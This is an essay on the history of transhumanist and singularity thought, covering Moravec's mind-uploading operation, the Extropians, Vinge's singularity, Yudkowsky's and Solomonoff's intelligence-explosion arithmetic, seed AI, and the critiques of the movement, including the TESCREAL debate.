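Some people who expected machines to overtake humans wanted to keep up with them rather than stop them. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec (1989) wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly" at machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby talk. He proposed moving human minds into computers, which is now called mind uploading. The idea became a regular topic for the Extropians, the group that gave transhumanism its modern form.

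### Max More and the Extropians

The British philosopher Max More (born Max O'Connor) and Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Bell had coined the word "extropy" as a metaphor for intelligence, order, vitality and the drive to improve. Their Extropy Institute opened an email list in 1991 and held conferences from 1994. In a 1990 essay, More defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that aim to use science and technology to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form and limits.

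That definition doesn't mention computers. But More reports in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that most transhumanists accept some form of functionalism, so they think a person's mind might persist if synthetic parts with the same functions gradually replaced their neurons.

*Extropy* ran at least four articles on such minds between 1992 and 1994, including one by Moravec and *If Uploads Come First* by the economist Robin Hanson. Filiss lists them in *Uploading*.

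### Moravec's operation

Moravec described the transfer as surgery on a conscious patient:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and pick up the pulses passing between neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer and runs it on a computer beside the patient. The hand sends the program the same signals that the tissue is receiving, and the surgeon adjusts the program until its output almost perfectly matches the tissue's.
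3. The patient presses a button. While it is down, electrodes override the layer's own signals and put the program's in their place. The patient presses and releases it until satisfied that it makes no difference.
4. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and starts on the next one.
5. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand and the old body dies. The surgeon then connects the computer to a new body.

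The patient can now turn up a control marked "speed" and think a thousand times faster. The program can move to a better computer, run on several at once, or travel between planets as a laser signal. A copy on tape serves as a backup in case of a fatal accident.

Each part of this plan relies on a different assumption:

| Part of the plan | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A program gives the same signals as a layer of brain | Interchangeability in principle, and brain tissue that a computer can simulate closely enough |
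| The program keeps up with the rest of the brain | Interchangeability in practice |
| The patient still has a mind when the skull is empty | Interchangeability of minds |
| The mind moves to another computer or runs faster | Interchangeability both in practice and of minds |
| Someone restored from tape is the same person | A theory of personal identity |

Moravec's procedure would probably need a far more powerful computer than he suggested. He estimated the brain's work at 10 trillion instructions a second, or about 100 a second for each neuron, assuming programs that don't imitate each cell. But his surgeon starts by matching the tissue's signals, and a neuron has thousands of connections. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) describes an earlier version in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons and sometimes merges several clumps into one more efficient program.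 Merging would save computing later, but the surgeon would still have to simulate each clump first.

Running the mind a thousand times faster would take a thousand times as much computing power, as well as changes to the program. Moravec noted that a month of events would then feel like a century, so the patient would need a bigger memory and a higher tolerance for boredom.

### Whether the patient survives

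Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990 and found the operation horrific. He thought the patient's awareness might fade without the patient noticing, because each loss would be small and less and less of the patient would be left to notice it.

If the program sends the right signals, the rest of the brain will react as before and the patient will report no difference, even if some experience has been lost. The button therefore tests only whether the simulation is accurate. Chalmers's later argument about replacing neurons with chips is a better defence of Moravec, because it at least gives a reason to doubt that experience could fade while a person sincerely reports that it hasn't.

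Moravec was more interested in whether the survivor would be the same person. He rejected "body identity", the view that a person is a particular piece of matter, in favour of "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process in a head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly." He compared a person to a sentence in a book, which remains one sentence however many copies the publisher prints. Two copies of a person start to diverge as soon as both are running. Moravec thought nothing would be lost if someone destroyed one immediately, but that destroying it after a year would be murder.

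It doesn't matter which copy of a sentence survives, but a copy of a person who learned that it was about to be destroyed might get little comfort from having a twin. Moravec dismissed such fears as an evolutionary "hangover" from a time when everyone had only one copy. He may be right, but the way computers work doesn't show that he is.

Moravec then went further and concluded that a person would survive any rewriting of their program that gave the same results, because the soul lies "in the mathematical equivalence". Programmers have tools that rewrite a program beyond recognition without changing its results. The young Gauss used a similar shortcut when he added the numbers from 1 to 100 as fifty pairs that each make 101. Moravec's conclusion is too generous, because a programmer could rewrite a program for a limited conversation as Block's giant table of replies, which gives the same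 answers with none of the thinking. To keep the person, Moravec would need a rule about which rewritings preserve enough of what happens inside.

Even if the pattern survived the transfer, it might not stay human. In his *Extropy* article, Moravec acknowledged that a mind fully adapted to life without a body "could in no sense be considered any longer human." Filiss took this as a concession that counted against pattern identity.

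McCarthy had read the manuscript for Harvard University Press. In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publishing it because it would stretch people's imaginations, but asked Moravec to admit more frankly to wishful thinking about very small computers. Penrose similarly complained that readers could not tell established science from speculation. His example was Moravec's suggestion that future computers could bring back the dead by calculating the past from the present. More computing power would not help, because nobody could measure the present accurately enough to start the calculation.

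### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had imagined a slow form of uploading in his story *True Names*, in which a dying woman replaces her failing abilities with programs one by one. At a symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this event the Singularity because existing models of the future would stop working there. (The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled von Neumann using the word in a similar way, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress.)

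Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. People might build superhumanly intelligent computers, or a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on computers, so Vinge based his predicted date mainly on the steady improvement of hardware.

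He knew that universality also allowed a machine to run a human mind slowly on weaker hardware. He thought this far-fetched because writing the software would take many false starts, and people would need computers substantially more powerful than a brain to get through them.

Faster hardware alone would produce only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that thinks more quickly. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. Strong superhumanity, which he thought mattered most for the future, would need a better mind. Universality helps somewhat with the weak kind, since the same program can run on a faster machine, but it doesn't show how to write a better program.

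Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023 without a Singularity. But he had also said, more carefully, that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed. Computers now prove new theorems and help design their successors, much as he expected of his first route. People still direct that work, though, and there has been no sudden runaway.

The other routes to superhuman intelligence have fallen behind AI. Vinge thought that enhancing people with computers would probably be easier than building a superhuman machine, and he suggested chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. Such tournaments took place, but chess programs later became so strong that a human partner adds little.

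Vinge also predicted that, if he was wrong, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. This did not happen. He mistakenly thought it would follow if Searle was right about machines and minds. Searle denied that running a program is enough for understanding, but a machine that understood nothing could still design good chips.

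### Two years, one year, six months

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, posted a simpler argument to the Extropians' email list. Computing power doubles every two years. If computers start doing the research themselves, at human speed, then after two years they finish hardware that is twice as fast and move onto it. The next doubling still takes them two years of their own time, but only one year passes for everyone else.

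| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 | 3 years |
| 3rd | 6 months | 8 | 3 years 6 months |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 1,024 | 4 years less 1.4 days |
| 20th | 2 minutes | about a million | 4 years less 2 minutes |

The intervals between doublings are 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... years, which add up to 4. Yudkowsky concluded that computing power would go to infinity four years after computers matched human researchers. If the computers could move to faster hardware continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, it would take only 2.9 years.

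Yudkowsky opened an essay with the same argument; *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a later version of that essay. The blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity* quotes 2021 as the date he got from the argument.

The arithmetic is correct, and universality supports one step of the argument, that the researchers can move to each new machine without anyone redesigning them. The other steps need separate support. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Hanson (1996) replied the same day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years.

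Hanson's second objection is the more damaging. Yudkowsky was assuming that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the one before. If each takes more, the total changes quickly:

| Extra thought each doubling needs, compared with the last | Time until infinity |
|---|---|
| None | 4 years |
| 50 per cent | 8 years |
| 100 per cent | Never; one doubling every two years |

In the last case, the researchers keep getting faster but the problems get harder at the same rate.

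He also assumed that only the speed of thought limits research. If manufacturing takes three months of the original two years and can't be hurried, the first ten doublings take six years and each later one takes just over three months. Speed would still grow extremely fast, but it would never reach infinity.

Another subscriber, Eugene Leitl (1996), denied that hardware was simply doubling. He said that progress came in jumps and that memory access speed was hardly improving. He expected the next jump when massively parallel machines became common. He wrongly thought computing was already near saturation, but the chips behind today's AI are massively parallel.

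Chess ratings give a rough measure of smartness. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, points out that computers' chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over thirty years while their computing power grew exponentially. The straight line partly reflects the way ratings work, so it supports Hanson's first objection less strongly than it seems to. A player rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64 per cent of the time, so each 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds against a fixed opponent, and whether intelligence "explodes" depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

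Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked how much chip development would slow down if Intel's engineers had only the computers of 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had those of 2018. He said he could not answer, but he did not think old computers would slow development to its 1998 pace, because people do much of the thinking and their brains run at the same speed whatever computers they use.

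### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, had already published a more careful argument of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He considered what would happen once people had a machine about as good as a human at solving problems in science and mathematics. Training the first such machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost very little, because one machine's memory can be copied into another. People could then add more computer scientists by buying more machines.

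Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on new machines. Then:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

The first equation means that the community grows faster when people spend more or computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers are working on it. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of the original size would double x every four years. Together the equations give:

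dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of c, the community reaches infinite size at a definite time. Ordinary exponential growth never does.

| Yearly spending R | What it would buy in a year at starting prices | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The equal of the whole human community | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | A tenth of it | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | A hundredth of it | 21.5 |

(Solving the equation again gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.)

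Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would fall a thousandfold, to $10,000, by 2025. Ten thousand artificial computer scientists would then cost $100 million. He calculated that spending $10 million a year would lead to infinity in about 2036. His $10,000 per brain is between two figures based on 2025 chip prices, one using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and the other using Bostrom's upper limit.

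The researchers in Yudkowsky's argument think faster over time, whereas in Solomonoff's their number grows. Unlike Yudkowsky, Solomonoff also included money. But both assumed that a given amount of research always improves computing by the same percentage, and neither argument leads to infinity without that assumption.

Solomonoff was also more cautious about what the infinity meant. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down, and that this one depended on technologies nobody had yet discovered. He expected at least a hundredfold growth. In his equations, with R at 0.1, the community reaches ten times its original size only about fourteen months before the infinite point and a hundred times about six weeks before it, so even his cautious forecast depends on the equations holding until shortly before that point.

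### Seed AI

Around 2000, when Yudkowsky helped set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, he shifted his focus from faster hardware to better software. He proposed a "seed AI", a program that people would design to understand and improve its own code. It could start well below human ability. Each improved version would make the next round of improvements without having to wait for new chips to be made.

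A seed AI's ability to rewrite itself depends on the stored program, which lets a computer read its own instructions, write new ones and run them. Most early self-modifying programs only changed the addresses in their instructions, but a seed AI has to work out which changes would make it more intelligent.

A seed AI would have to keep getting better at finding improvements, not just be able to rewrite itself. For example, a compiler is a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Suppose someone writes one whose output runs 20 per cent faster than the old compiler's, and uses it to compile itself. It now runs faster, but it makes the same translations as before, so compiling it again gains nothing.

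Solomonoff had reported some discouraging evidence. Newell and Simon had tried and failed to get the General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko succeeded in several areas, but he could not get it to find good rules of thumb for its own use. Universality means that a computer can run an improved program once the seed AI has found one, but it does not help the seed AI find it.

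An outline for a *Singularity paper* on the LessWrong Wiki distinguishes self-improvement up to the level of a human programmer, self-improvement beyond that level, and the gains from copying minds and running them faster. The distinction is useful because a program that could not improve its own code could still gain from being copied and run faster.

Today's AI improves its successors differently than a seed AI would. Much of what a language model can do depends on billions of trained numbers that nobody, including the model, can edit as a programmer edits code. A model can write better software for training the next model, but someone then has to pay for the training. So the delays that Yudkowsky hoped to avoid by turning to software have partly returned.

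### The mind as information

In *Transhumanism* (2022), the anthropologist Abou Farman traces these ideas to cybernetics and its accounts of signals and feedback. According to Farman, transhumanists came to think that everything consists of information, or at least can be described as information. If so, a mind is a pattern of information that can move from a brain to a computer.

"Consists of" is a much stronger claim than "can capture". A computer can hold a complete description of a bridge, but the description can't carry traffic. Uploading requires minds to differ from bridges in this respect, and functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether they do.

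Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, objected that uploading brings back the idea that the mind is separate from matter. Max More replies that such critics confuse functionalism with dualism, since functionalists still think a mind needs some physical form. That is a fair defence of More's own view, but Moravec accepted much of the charge. He wrote that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications" and wondered whether a person described in a book that nobody was reading might still have experiences.

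Farman's own objection is that transhumanists value only the kinds of intelligence that computers can express, which narrows their idea of what people could become. Andrew Pickering, a historian of cybernetics, gives meditation and psychedelic experiments as examples of what transhumanists neglect. The criticism applies better to Moravec than to More, whose Principles of Extropy also called for emotional and psychological refinement.

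### Three futures and their politics

In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studied mainly American writings from the 1960s onwards and found three accounts of how a posthuman future would arrive. She connected them with attempts to remake liberalism after the Second World War.

| Future | Technology | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Promethean | Cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival | Individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves |
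| Spontaneous | Nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom | Markets, which bring order to scattered knowledge |
| Scalar | Artificial superintelligence | The rational adding up of individual interests over the long term |

The Extropians of the 1990s fit the market version well. Max More recalls that many, perhaps most, transhumanists were then broadly libertarian, and the Extropians' principles favoured decentralised power and open societies. Moravec is harder to place. The patient in his account of uploading chooses the operation and the style of the new body, like a Promethean individual. But Moravec also expected uploaded people to trade memories and skills until each person was only a temporary combination of fragments, which makes it unclear whose freedom is at stake.

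### The TESCREAL debate

Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, make a much harsher criticism. Timnit Gebru is an AI researcher, and Émile Torres is a philosopher who used to defend longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important concerns in ethics. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement, and its systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while their makers talk of safety and benefiting humanity. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead.

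The claim about eugenics has some historical basis. Julian Huxley, the biologist who used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a eugenicist. But More says that the modern movement coined the word independently and came across Huxley's use of it years later. If that is right, the shared word is poor evidence that the movement descends from eugenics. Farman points to other links, including calls for human enhancement that leave out people who can't get it. These are better evidence, though they show more clearly that transhumanism resembles eugenics than that it descends from it.

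In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan thinks the acronym TESCREAL is useful for explaining what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying it will cause deaths. They disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will determine much of the future. Brennan objects when Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single ideology. For example, an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist, and many of the repugnant thought experiments that Torres attacks are ordinary exercises in academic ethics.

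Brennan is right that the label lumps together people who disagree, but that does not settle whether particular AI systems harm people or concentrate power. Gebru and Torres could be right about those harms even if they are wrong about eugenics, and tracing an idea to eugenicists would not by itself show that it is false.

Another common criticism is that transhumanism is religion in disguise. The novelist Charles Stross called the Singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds". Pilsch (2017), in *Transhumanism*, accepts that the resemblance is strong but thinks the comparison misses something new. Earlier inventions let people imitate the powers of gods only metaphorically, whereas transhumanists want to put technology into their own bodies and literally live for ever.

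### Cryonics, nanotechnology and science fiction

The wish to escape death is much older than the computer. The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, wanted science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived. In 1929, seven years before Turing's paper, the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined brains that lived on without their bodies.

Cryonics did more than computing to bring the movement together. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, published a story about freezing and immortality in 1948 and a serious proposal in the 1960s. Few people volunteered to be frozen, but according to Farman, space enthusiasts, biologists, science-fiction readers and computer scientists gathered around cryonics before transhumanism had a name. Max More later ran Alcor, the main American cryonics company.

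The influences are also hard to separate in Ettinger's work. In 1965 he used cybernetics to suggest that a person might continue in some artificial form, and in 1972 he wrote of storing personalities in electronic data banks, an idea he took from science fiction. In 1986 Eric Drexler described nanotechnology, which offered tools small enough to repair a frozen brain or read out a living one. More considers nanotechnology especially influential, and Moravec's surgeon, with microscopic machinery in its hand, needs something like it.

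Comparing Moravec's patient with Bernal's shows what computing added to the idea. Bernal's patient is a brain kept alive in a machine. It can't be copied, backed up or sent by laser, and it thinks at the speed of its cells. Moravec treated the mind as a program, so his patient could be copied, backed up and run at different speeds, as computer programs can.

Transhumanism does not depend on whether uploading works. More writes that the philosophy requires no particular technology or timetable, and someone who thinks a copy would be a different person can still hope for longer life through medicine. Yudkowsky's and Solomonoff's growth arguments do not depend on uploading either, because they require machines that can do research but not machines that preserve anyone's identity.
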